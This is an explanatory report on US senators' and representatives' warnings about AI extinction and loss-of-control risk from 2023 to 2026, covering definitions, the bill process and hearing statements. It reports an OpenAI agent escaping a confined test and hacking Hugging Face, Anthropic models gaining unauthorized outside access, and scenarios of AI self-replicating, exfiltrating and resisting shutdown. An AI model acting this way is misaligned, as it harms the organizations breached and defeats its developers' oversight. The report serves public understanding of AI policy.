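# Members of the US Congress who have warned of existential or loss-of-control risk from AI

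## What counts as a warning, and how a bill moves

Since 2023, a growing number of United States senators and representatives have warned in newspaper articles, committee hearings, speeches and interviews that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity or escape human control. Some have also written bills about it. The members who have given warnings come from both parties, and their concerns differ. One fears that AI will stop obeying people, while another fears that a terrorist will use AI that works as intended. Many are only repeating what a scientist told them. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), lawmakers had still not agreed on a federal framework for AI by July 2026, and the technology remained subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes.

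Three events outside Congress form the background:

- November 2022: OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, releases ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the general public.
- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, publishes a one-sentence statement about extinction.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that one of its agents (an agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

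The 2023 statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories, whom the center confirmed by email or in person, included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center kept the text short on purpose. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and a succinct statement might help them do so. Because the statement gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone, signing it commits a person to little more than the view that the danger is serious. Not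 everyone in the industry agreed. IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, told a Senate briefing that she did not think AI was an existential risk, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*.

Hugging Face, a startup that hosts open-source models and datasets, reported the breach in mid-July 2026, describing an AI-led attack unlike any it had handled before. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own agent, which had escaped a confined security test and reached the internet, according to Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, later warned that its models had also left their testing environments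 and gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. An Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 set off a separate round of responses in Congress.

### The dangers and their names

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security) defines it more narrowly, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Congress adopted that wording in December 2022, within a month of ChatGPT's release, in a law on planning for disasters. The law's examples of threats include pandemics, asteroids and "emerging technologies", but its definitions do not mention AI.

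Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, a system might copy itself to computers its developers do not know about and keep running there after they try to shut it down. People disagree about how bad the situation must be for the term to apply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, uses it only for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, some experts find it plausible that loss of control could lead to human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. The report judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems could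 not yet cause such a scenario but were improving in the relevant skills.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, defined loss of control much more broadly in a 2025 bill. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes their definition. A system can meet it in any of several ways, including by behaving contrary to its instructions, operating beyond the scope its designers intended, or subverting shutdown. Read literally, this includes a coding assistant that ignores an order. Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, reports and research papers, found no consensus, and proposed a scale instead. At the low end, "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain.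 "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction, and is the only category that coincides with existential risk.

Whether the July 2026 breach counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The German broadcaster DW wrote without qualification that OpenAI had lost control. The agent operated beyond the scope its designers intended, which meets Hawley and Blumenthal's definition. The breach may not meet the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and OpenAI traced it to its own agent within days of Hugging Face's announcement. A member who says that AI has already escaped control is therefore right by the first definition and probably wrong by the second.

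Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do harm while the system itself obeys them. The usual example is a novice who builds a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out such help. They also point out that misuse can overlap with loss of control. Someone could order a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI, and the system would then be obeying that person but outside everyone else's control.

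Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of ability, so a member who wants to halt superintelligence has not, by that alone, said what harm it would do. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, such as a single system that could replace an accountant, a programmer and a patent lawyer. Bills define it in different ways, and Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, such as a system that could outdo the world's best research teams in every field at once. Researchers disagree about whether loss of control requires anything so powerful. Stix and colleagues note that some describe the risk in terms of superintelligence, while for the computer scientist Stuart Russell a "sufficiently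 capable machine" is enough.

Of these terms, "catastrophic" and "extreme" cause the most trouble because they describe the size of a disaster but not its cause. California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), in the text that appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident can involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or one that evades the control of its developer or user, so the term covers both misuse and loss of control. The casualty threshold is also about eight orders of magnitude below extinction.

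Federal law adds to the confusion by using "catastrophic" for harms of different scales. A "catastrophic incident" in the U.S. Code can be any natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area, whereas a "global catastrophic risk" threatens civilization worldwide. When a group of House members formed an AI safety caucus in November 2026, their press release, which Smalley quotes, listed "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control over advanced systems" as separate items, applying "catastrophic" only to misuse.

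"Extreme" has the same problem. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican who left Congress in January 2025, and three colleagues used "extreme risks" in a 2024 framework for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats enabled by AI, most of which involve misuse. Bengio and colleagues also use "extreme" to describe the potential severity of loss of control. Neither word alone makes a statement a warning about extinction or loss of control.

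### Two questions for each statement

A warning is first-person if the member asserts the danger as his or her own view, and relayed if the member quotes or asks about someone else's fear without endorsing it. Relayed warnings are common at hearings, where members are there to ask questions.

A member may warn of extinction, loss of control, misuse, or something else, such as lost jobs. Extinction is an outcome, while loss of control and misuse are ways it could happen, so one sentence can name two of these dangers. In that case, both belong in the record.

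If a senator said at a hearing, "The people who build AI tell me it could wipe out the human race," the warning would count as relayed, because the senator may well share the builders' fear but has not said so. Adding "and I believe them" would make it first-person. The danger is extinction, but the cause should be left unspecified, since the builders might have meant a runaway system or terrorists misusing AI. If the senator had said that AI could wipe out half the jobs in Ohio, the danger would fall under "something else", even though the verb is the same. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction, classing effects on employment as a systemic risk, loss of control as a malfunction, and malicious use as a separate category.

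Some statements are harder to classify. In 2024 Romney told Roll Call that no American regulation yet restricted actions that could lead to "existential, or health, or other serious consequences", and that he and others would like to see some. This is a first-person warning because he was speaking for himself. But he named existential consequences alongside health ones, gave no cause for either, and didn't mention loss of control. His statement therefore counts at most as a warning of existential consequences among others.

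### From a letter to a law

A warning has no legal effect. To get from words to law, members have to pass through these stages, roughly in this order:

1. Letter or framework. Members write to an official or publish an outline of what a law should do. Neither binds anyone, and many bills skip this stage.
2. Bill. A member, the sponsor, introduces a legal text in his or her own chamber. Colleagues who formally add their names are cosponsors.
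3. Referral. The chamber's leadership assigns the bill to one or more committees according to subject. Most bills stop here.
4. Hearing. The committee questions witnesses. Committees also hold hearings on a subject when no bill is before them.
5. Committee vote. Members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.
6. Floor votes. The House and the Senate must both pass the same text. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold a bill up unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.
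7. Signature. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with two thirds of each chamber.

The first page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on emergency shutdowns of AI systems, shows a bill in its early stages. Lieu is its sponsor, and Roll Call names Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as cosponsor. The page lists the 119th Congress, its second session and Lieu's name, but has blanks for the bill's number and committee, which the House fills in after a member hands in the text. The page is stamped July 13, 2026. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, and news reports presented it alongside the Hugging Face breach. But the stamp shows that a draft existed eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so that disclosure can't have prompted the first draft.

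One common way for sponsors to improve a bill's odds is to arrange a companion bill. A senator and a representative introduce the same or nearly the same text in their own chambers, so that committees in both can work on it at once. This saves time and signals support, but both chambers still have to pass a single version.

The other is a rider, a provision that members attach to a larger bill that is almost sure to pass. Their favorite bill for this is the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The federal definition of existential risk became law this way, as part of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress enacted inside the defense act for fiscal year 2023, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Riders are hard to use as evidence of what members believe, because hundreds of members voted for that defense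 act and we can infer almost nothing from their votes about their views on human extinction.

A bill lapses if it is not finished by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, even if one chamber has passed it. Voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate every second November, and the new Congress convenes the following January. A sponsor who is still in office can reintroduce a lapsed bill, but it gets a new number and a new referral and starts from the beginning. The last chance to pass a bill is the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, when the defense act often passes. The 118th Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025. The 119th ends on January 3, 2027, and every AI bill that has not become law or been sent to the president by then will lapse.

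## Articles and signed statements by Ted Lieu and Bernie Sanders

An article is better evidence of a member's view than a remark on the way to a vote, because the member has had time to choose the words, usually with staff checking them, and doesn't depend on a reporter to quote them in context. For the same reasons, what the member leaves out also carries some weight. But members write articles to persuade, often in support of a bill they are about to introduce, so a member may include a frightening example because it will sway readers rather than because it is the member's greatest worry. A signature on an open letter is weaker evidence of a member's detailed views, since the signer can only accept or reject wording that someone else chose.

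Lieu and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, have both addressed the subject often enough to make comparing their earlier and later statements worthwhile. Their talks and interviews also help, mainly by clarifying what their articles and signed statements leave vague.

### Lieu, 2023 to 2026

Lieu studied computer science at Stanford and is, by his own count, one of three members of Congress with a degree in the subject. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, he published *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* in the New York Times (Lieu, 2023). He had ChatGPT write the first paragraph, which he disclosed in the second. ChatGPT's paragraph describes autonomous weapons roaming the streets, biased systems making decisions about people's lives, and hackers launching "devastating cyberattacks". Lieu wrote that it reflected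 his views.

Lieu went on to list more ordinary dangers. Teachers can't tell whether a student wrote an essay, and fake videos look real. A Tesla in self-driving mode apparently malfunctioned and stopped suddenly in a San Francisco tunnel, causing a pileup that injured nine people. Social media algorithms have helped radicalize terrorists. Facial recognition is less accurate for people with darker skin, and without rules on its use, it could let governments and companies track everyone's location. He wanted a commission, and eventually a federal agency, to address these dangers.

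Lieu's list of dangers doesn't include extinction or loss of control. The Tesla comes closest, but a car that brakes for no reason is a faulty product, and Lieu noted that the exact cause was still uncertain. He also wrote that AI "thinks exponentially faster than humans". Other people use this point as the first step in an argument about losing control, but Lieu made it in a paragraph about AI's benefits, alongside fraud prevention and the early detection of disease. The article is a first-person warning, and the dangers it describes are mostly "something else", with some misuse in the part that ChatGPT wrote.

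That same week he also had ChatGPT write a House resolution. According to MSNBC, he told the chatbot that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". TIME called it the first piece of federal legislation written by an AI and reported that Lieu didn't need to edit the text. The resolution is very weak evidence of what he feared. A formal text is usually trusted because the member weighed the wording, but Lieu contributed only a prompt, which mentions no danger.

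Four months later, Lieu signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement on extinction. His name is near the top of the list, between the computer scientist Dawn Song and Bill Gates, and he is the only member of Congress among the first 200 names. By signing, he personally warned of extinction, but the statement gives no cause, so we have to look at his own words to learn which cause he had in mind.

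Lieu spoke about AI at the Rotary Club of Beverly Hills in August 2023. According to Beverly Hills Courier's *Rep. Lieu Sounds AI Warning Bell in BH Rotary Speech* (2023), he sorted the AI that concerns a lawmaker into three "buckets": AI that can "destroy the world", such as automated weapons; AI that can kill an individual, such as self-driving cars; and AI that harms society, such as biased hiring software. He also described his bill to ensure that AI could never launch a nuclear weapon by itself. He ended by saying of AI that "it's not sentient. It's a tool".

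At the Rotary Club, Lieu used the phrase as the name of a category, in which he put a machine with access to nuclear weapons. The phrase also circulates online as "destroy the world, literally", without a date or occasion, and in that form it sounds like a forecast.

Lieu's warning about nuclear weapons is a strange case for the two-question test. He introduced the nuclear bill in April 2023, a month before he signed the extinction statement. Selvin (2023) explains in *Congressman Ted Lieu*, a profile for a UCLA magazine, that the bill would bar federal money for launching any nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". Nobody in this scenario has to be malicious, so it isn't quite misuse. If a launch system fired on a false alarm, it would be acting against its designers' intentions, which would meet the broad definition of loss of control in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill. But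 the system would not have to be very intelligent or resist being switched off, and people could prevent the disaster by never giving it the authority to launch. Selvin aptly compares the scenario to Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the doomsday machine destroys the world by working exactly as its builders intended. Lieu was warning in the first person about a disaster on the largest scale, caused by people handing a decision to a machine.

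Lieu used the same three buckets at a Washington Post event in September 2023, which MeriTalk covered. He said Congress could ignore most AI, such as smart toasters, but might want to think about a small part of it that includes the three buckets. He also said it was too soon to legislate, and that if someone told him to regulate AI next week, "I don't know how we would even define it." The month before, he had told TIME that if other countries were not adopting rules that would harm innovation, the United States should avoid them too, "unless we actually have to". In the same year that he called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, Lieu was in no hurry to regulate AI in general, though he wanted to legislate on a few specific uses.

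In June 2024 Lieu told Roll Call that he remained concerned about existential risks. The word "existential" is from the reporter's paraphrase, but the examples are Lieu's. He and Representative Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, had worked on a provision in that year's defense bill to keep a human involved in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. He was also looking at the possibility that AI would give someone instructions for a better chemical or biological weapon, which he found harder to prevent. "We're still gathering data and trying to explore," he said. Lieu was giving his own warning of existential risk, but the causes he cited were the nuclear scenario again and, for the first time, misuse, not an AI that escapes its developers.

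After that, Lieu's tone changed more than his list of dangers. In April 2025 he called the progress of AI "simultaneously amazing and alarming", according to his office. That November he gave a TEDx talk in Los Angeles. His office's press release for the talk, *Congress MUST Regulate AI NOW!* (2025), has the same three categories of danger as the Rotary speech, but he now called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which got its modern form in the 1930s after a medicine containing antifreeze killed more than 100 people. He wanted Congress to regulate AI before people died.

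In June 2026 Lieu and two other Democrats, Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, rejected a draft AI bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they wrote that the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment". On July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, Lieu repeated the phrase he had used in 2023, saying "I am still freaked out by AI" and that it had accelerated "much more quickly than I thought possible", according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026).

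A month later, Lieu (2026) described a different danger in *AI is already too powerful*. He used the breach to argue that an AI system can be dangerous even if no human or machine intends harm. If he sends his son to buy a gallon of milk with $4 and the price has gone up to $5, his son comes home without milk and doesn't rob a bank to make up the difference. Lieu wrote that an AI agent fixed on its goal has no such common sense. He still worried about what would happen when someone gave a model bad intent, but he concluded that "Humans must remain in control. Not the machines." Lieu is warning of loss of control in his own voice, with misuse as a secondary concern, and he doesn't mention extinction.

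Lieu's stated fear therefore changed, but late. From 2023 until the end of 2025 he kept to the same three categories and became more impatient with Congress. He did not put a disobedient system at the center of his warnings until the summer of 2026. The breach gave him an example, but he probably had the idea already, since his AI Kill Switch Act was in draft before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. He also recalled in the August article that about a year earlier he had let an AI agent pitch an article to the Los Angeles Times, and had set up a new email account for it because he "could not predict what it would do" with his real one. He was writing in hindsight and the story suited his argument, but it suggests that using agents had begun to change his mind by 2025.

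### Sanders, from wealth to control

Sanders started with who owns the technology. In a 2025 Gizmodo interview, *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, he said that almost all the gains from rising productivity over the past 50 years had gone to companies and their owners, and he feared that AI would continue the pattern. He said "the most important issue" was whether workers benefit, and he proposed a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay. He also worried about what happens to people who spend their days talking to chatbots instead of friends.

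Loss of control came up when the interviewer asked whether Sanders had talked to experts. He had just got off the phone with one of the world's leading AI researchers, whom he would not name. On job losses, he said that experts disagreed, but he sided with those who expect massive losses ("I tend to agree with them"). On control, he said that "very, very knowledgeable people" worried that humans would not be able to control AI and that it might control us, but he did not say whether he agreed. He took the fear seriously, insisting that it was "not science fiction", but he called it "kind of the doomsday scenario" and attributed it to people in the industry. By the two-question test, he gave a first-person warning about jobs and relayed a warning about loss of control, which the headline puts first.

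Sanders wrote more about control in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an article for the Guardian in late 2025. The opening paragraph refers to "a very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. Sanders then lists questions that he and his staff intended to answer for Congress. The first is whether a handful of billionaires should be in charge of the change AI brings, and the next ones cover jobs, democracy and privacy, human relationships, the environment and war. The last is "Is AI an existential threat to human control of the planet?"

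He gives much more evidence for the economic argument than for the argument about control. A report he had released the month before found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, including 40% of registered nurses and 89% of fast-food workers. He also quotes Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting large job losses. He supports the argument about control with HAL, the computer that turns against a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and with Geoffrey Hinton's remark to him that it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. He then asks whether humans could lose control of the planet.

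Something can be smarter than people and still do what they tell it, so the argument also needs a reason to think that a smarter AI would pursue its own aims and that nobody could stop it. Experts disagree about this, and the article uses HAL in place of a reason. The phrase "existential threat" could also mislead, because Sanders says that human control might cease to exist, not the human species. A permanent loss of control could still count as an existential risk in the broad sense, but not under the U.S. Code, which requires extinction.

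Sanders's article is best read as a tentative first-person warning of loss of control, though this is a close call, and most of the article is first-person warnings about wealth and jobs. He cites Hinton and raises loss of control as a question, which suggests he is relaying Hinton's warning. But nearly the whole article consists of questions, including whether the AI revolution is meant "simply to make the very rich even richer", on which his view is well known. The question form is therefore a matter of style here and little evidence of doubt. He also follows the question about control with "How do we stop that extraordinary threat?", which assumes there is a threat to stop.

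By about the end of 2025, Sanders was stating the concern rather than posing it as a question. Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI, says 'science-fiction fear' of it running the world* reported an interview in which he said the fear of AI running the world was not so outrageous an idea. He was giving his own view, though he stopped well short of calling that outcome likely. He also discussed a possible moratorium on new data centers and the motives of the billionaires investing in AI, who he thought wanted to get "richer and even more powerful". On CNN that December, he again began with workers, according to The Washington Times (2025), and said some experts believe AI could soon surpass human intelligence.

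In early 2026, Bernie Sanders told a group of students that the country needed to slow AI down, but he was still focused on jobs and emotional dependence rather than loss of control. *'Slow this thing down'*, an account of the talk on his website, describes him reading out industry leaders' predictions of automation and citing projections that tens of millions of jobs could be lost. The students laughed when he mentioned a Washington restaurant with a Valentine's Day special for people and their "AI buddies". He then raised his own concerns, asking what happens to people who depend on AI for emotional support or no longer have work as a part of their lives.

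The change is clearest in a public panel that Sanders hosted in 2026, titled *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. His guests were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Control, which had earlier come last in a list about the economy, was the reason for this event. In the transcript published by the newsletter Pekingnology, Zeng says that catastrophe does not require superintelligence, because people already misunderstand the systems they have. Sanders summarizes Zeng's concern, saying that without control the technology "could escape us with calamitous impacts", and asks whether he has understood correctly. Zeng says yes. Sanders is relaying a warning here, and quoting his sentence without the question that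 follows makes it look like his own claim. His choice of title and guests is better evidence of how seriously he had come to take the subject.

Sanders's arguments about wealth and control are in some tension. The first assumes that AI will work and obey its owners, since otherwise they couldn't use it to get richer, while the second is that it may end up obeying nobody. A shorter work week wouldn't stop a system from escaping its developers, and millions might still lose their jobs to a system that everyone could control. Sanders connects the two arguments through motive. "The greed of billionaires controls the process," he told Gizmodo, and people racing for profit may also take risks with control. By September 3, 2026, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, he had combined the two arguments. According to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial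 Superintelligence*, the aim was to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

### The 2025 statement against superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asked for much more than the statement Lieu had signed. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom and control to "potential human extinction". A member who signed would be backing a specific and drastic policy, but any of these concerns could be the reason.

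Probably no sitting member of Congress signed at the launch. The organizers wanted to show political breadth, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* mentions Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and "seven former Members of Congress from both sides of the aisle". If a current senator or representative had signed, the organizers would surely have mentioned it. The launch release on the institute's website, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), names Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry but nobody from Congress.

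The one possible exception is Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him under the heading of comments by signers in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But Beyer said that developers and policymakers must consider the danger of superintelligence "raised by these leading thinkers", which suggests that he did not sign the statement himself. He endorsed taking the danger seriously but did not ask for a prohibition.

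The absence of sitting members among the signatories is weak evidence of how many share the fear, because a member who wants a ban can introduce a bill, as Sanders later did, or support a letter without signing it. On August 4, 2026, Josh Gottheimer backed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed. In his office's statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he called the advance of AI tools "deeply concerning" and said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organizations "on their own". This is a first-person warning of loss of control in the broad sense. He also called for mandatory rules on AI, especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

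## What members said in committee hearings

Hearing transcripts are a good record of what members said, because members speak under their own names on a known date and the official transcript includes slips that staff would have cut from an article. They are less reliable as evidence of what members believe. Staff draft many of the questions and each member gets only a few minutes, so a senator who asks about extinction may just have picked the most striking line from a briefing paper. Opening statements are better evidence of belief because the member chooses the subject, and so are replies to witnesses, because nobody can fully script them in advance.

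The choice of committee also affects which dangers come up. On September 19, 2023, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI threats to national security. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Mitt Romney was its senior Republican. Discussion of national security naturally turns to misuse by terrorists and hostile states, so a member's silence about loss of control at such a hearing is only weak evidence that the member isn't worried about it.

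### Blumenthal reads Altman's line

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Richard Blumenthal chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and well-known critic of current AI. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal opened by playing a recording in which software trained on his floor speeches imitated his voice, reading remarks ChatGPT had written about personal data, disinformation and inequality. He then said in his own words that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution in which millions of workers would lose their jobs.

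Blumenthal began his questions to Altman about jobs by quoting Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," which he called his own biggest long-term nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

Altman talked about jobs, saying he expected AI to automate some of them and create better ones. He described GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery talked about retraining workers. Marcus then returned to the question, saying he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He still did not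 mention extinction, although he signed the one-sentence statement about it two weeks later.

Under the two-question test, Blumenthal's remarks contain two warnings. The warning of extinction is relayed, because he quoted Altman without endorsing the words and replaced the danger with a milder one. The warning about jobs is first-person and falls under "something else". Only the jobs warning is evidence of what Blumenthal himself feared, and it matches his opening statement. The phrase "existence of humanity" appears under his name in the transcript, but it is not grounds for listing him among members who have warned of extinction.

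Blumenthal's reading of the line is hard to defend, because losing a job does not threaten a person's existence. He may have misunderstood Altman, or he may have wanted a dramatic way to introduce the subject he cared about most. There is some evidence that he knew the line was about more than jobs. Near the end of the hearing, Altman said that they had spent most of their time on current risks and should also discuss how to handle more capable systems. Blumenthal replied that the two of them had talked privately, and that the greater danger from such systems "certainly may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". He was giving his own warning here, but he did not say what the danger was.

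### Kennedy's hypothesis and the other senators

At the same hearing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that three hypotheses were true. The first was that many members of Congress do not understand AI, and the second was that this might not stop them from rushing to regulate it in a way that hurt the technology. The third was that there is likely "a berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" that could, intentionally or not, use AI to "kill all of us" painfully. He then asked each witness to name two or three reforms in plain English.

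Kennedy's remark is best treated as a hypothetical about extinction. It doesn't fit the test neatly, because he wasn't quoting anybody but wasn't quite asserting the danger either. He asked the witnesses to accept all three hypotheses "for the moment", and one of them was a warning about Congress. The wording also sounds like a joke. Still, the remark shows that he had heard of the idea and thought it worth a question. The cause he had in mind was people using AI maliciously or carelessly, not a system with aims of its own.

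Kennedy had asked about reckless people, but Altman's answer addressed loss of control. Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Marcus suggested a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before any product reaches 100 million people. Kennedy called that "a good one", though he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

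Ten other senators, besides Blumenthal, Kennedy and Josh Hawley, took part in the questioning. Their main concerns were much closer to everyday politics:

| Senator | Party and state | Main concerns on May 16, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Durbin | Democrat, Illinois | Repeating the mistake of shielding online platforms from lawsuits |
| Lindsey Graham | Republican, South Carolina | The lack of an agency to license AI; drones that choose their own targets |
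| Marsha Blackburn | Republican, Tennessee | Privacy; songwriters whose work trains AI without their consent |
| Amy Klobuchar | Democrat, Minnesota | False information about polling places; the decline of local news |
| Chris Coons | Democrat, Delaware | Elections, and AI that undermines faith in democracy |
| Mazie Hirono | Democrat, Hawaii | Fake images and election fraud; "major harms" from the use of AGI |
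| Alex Padilla | Democrat, California | Bias, and neglect of languages other than English |
| Jon Ossoff | Democrat, Georgia | Police searches based on predicted behavior; the safety of children |
| Cory Booker | Democrat, New Jersey | A few companies controlling the technology |
| Peter Welch | Democrat, Vermont | Disinformation, which he called "the biggest threat" |

None of the ten warned of extinction or of an AI system that escapes its developers. Hirono was thinking about more advanced AI, but she described harm from its use. The drone Graham described comes closest to a machine acting by itself, and it resembles the automated weapons in Ted Lieu's speeches. Late in the hearing, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". He didn't think AI had reached that point yet, but he wanted Congress to consider how it would regulate machines that could do more than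 hold a conversation.

### What Blumenthal and Hawley feared

When the subcommittee met again on July 25, 2023, Blumenthal talked much more about losing control. The extinction statement had come out in the meantime, and he had read the written testimony of the day's witnesses: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to that hearing's transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept telling him that AI was "scary". He said they focused on "the science fiction image" of a device out of control, copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses, and that the witnesses' testimony had reinforced those nightmares.

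He first mentioned extinction as a view held by the three witnesses and many other experts, although he also called the witnesses' views "objective, fact-based", which is close to saying that he believed them. Later in the same statement he warned of extinction in his own voice, though briefly, saying "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs". In May he had described job loss as his biggest nightmare, but now it was one of several.

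Blumenthal gave the clearest first-person warning of loss of control by a senator at either hearing. He wanted a new agency to make rules and fund research on countermeasures against AI that resists "any turning off" or starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. In his second round of questions, he said the phrase "superhuman AI" made him think of a system that could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide that Joe Biden should not be the next president, or contaminate Washington's water supply. He insisted that these were no longer science fiction.

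Blumenthal's warning partly combined two of the witnesses' warnings. Amodei had testified that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps that keep most people from making biological weapons. That is a risk of misuse, because a person still has to want the weapon. Amodei expected the risks from truly autonomous systems to come later, though perhaps not much later. Blumenthal described loss of control using the viruses and short timeline from the misuse warning. He told the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio disagreed, replying that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research. Blumenthal's fear of loss of control was probably sincere, but these experts had not given him his timeline for it.

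The witnesses did support his call for action. Bengio estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely to appear, but he said society would still need countermeasures because some people would break the rules. Russell proposed a kill switch that developers would have to activate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Blumenthal asked about such "safety brakes", though he admitted that a model spreading like a virus "seems a bit like science fiction". Amodei supported the idea because he thought the science of testing was young and a dangerous system would eventually pass the tests. Three years later, OpenAI's agent met one of Russell's conditions for using the kill switch when it broke into Hugging Face.

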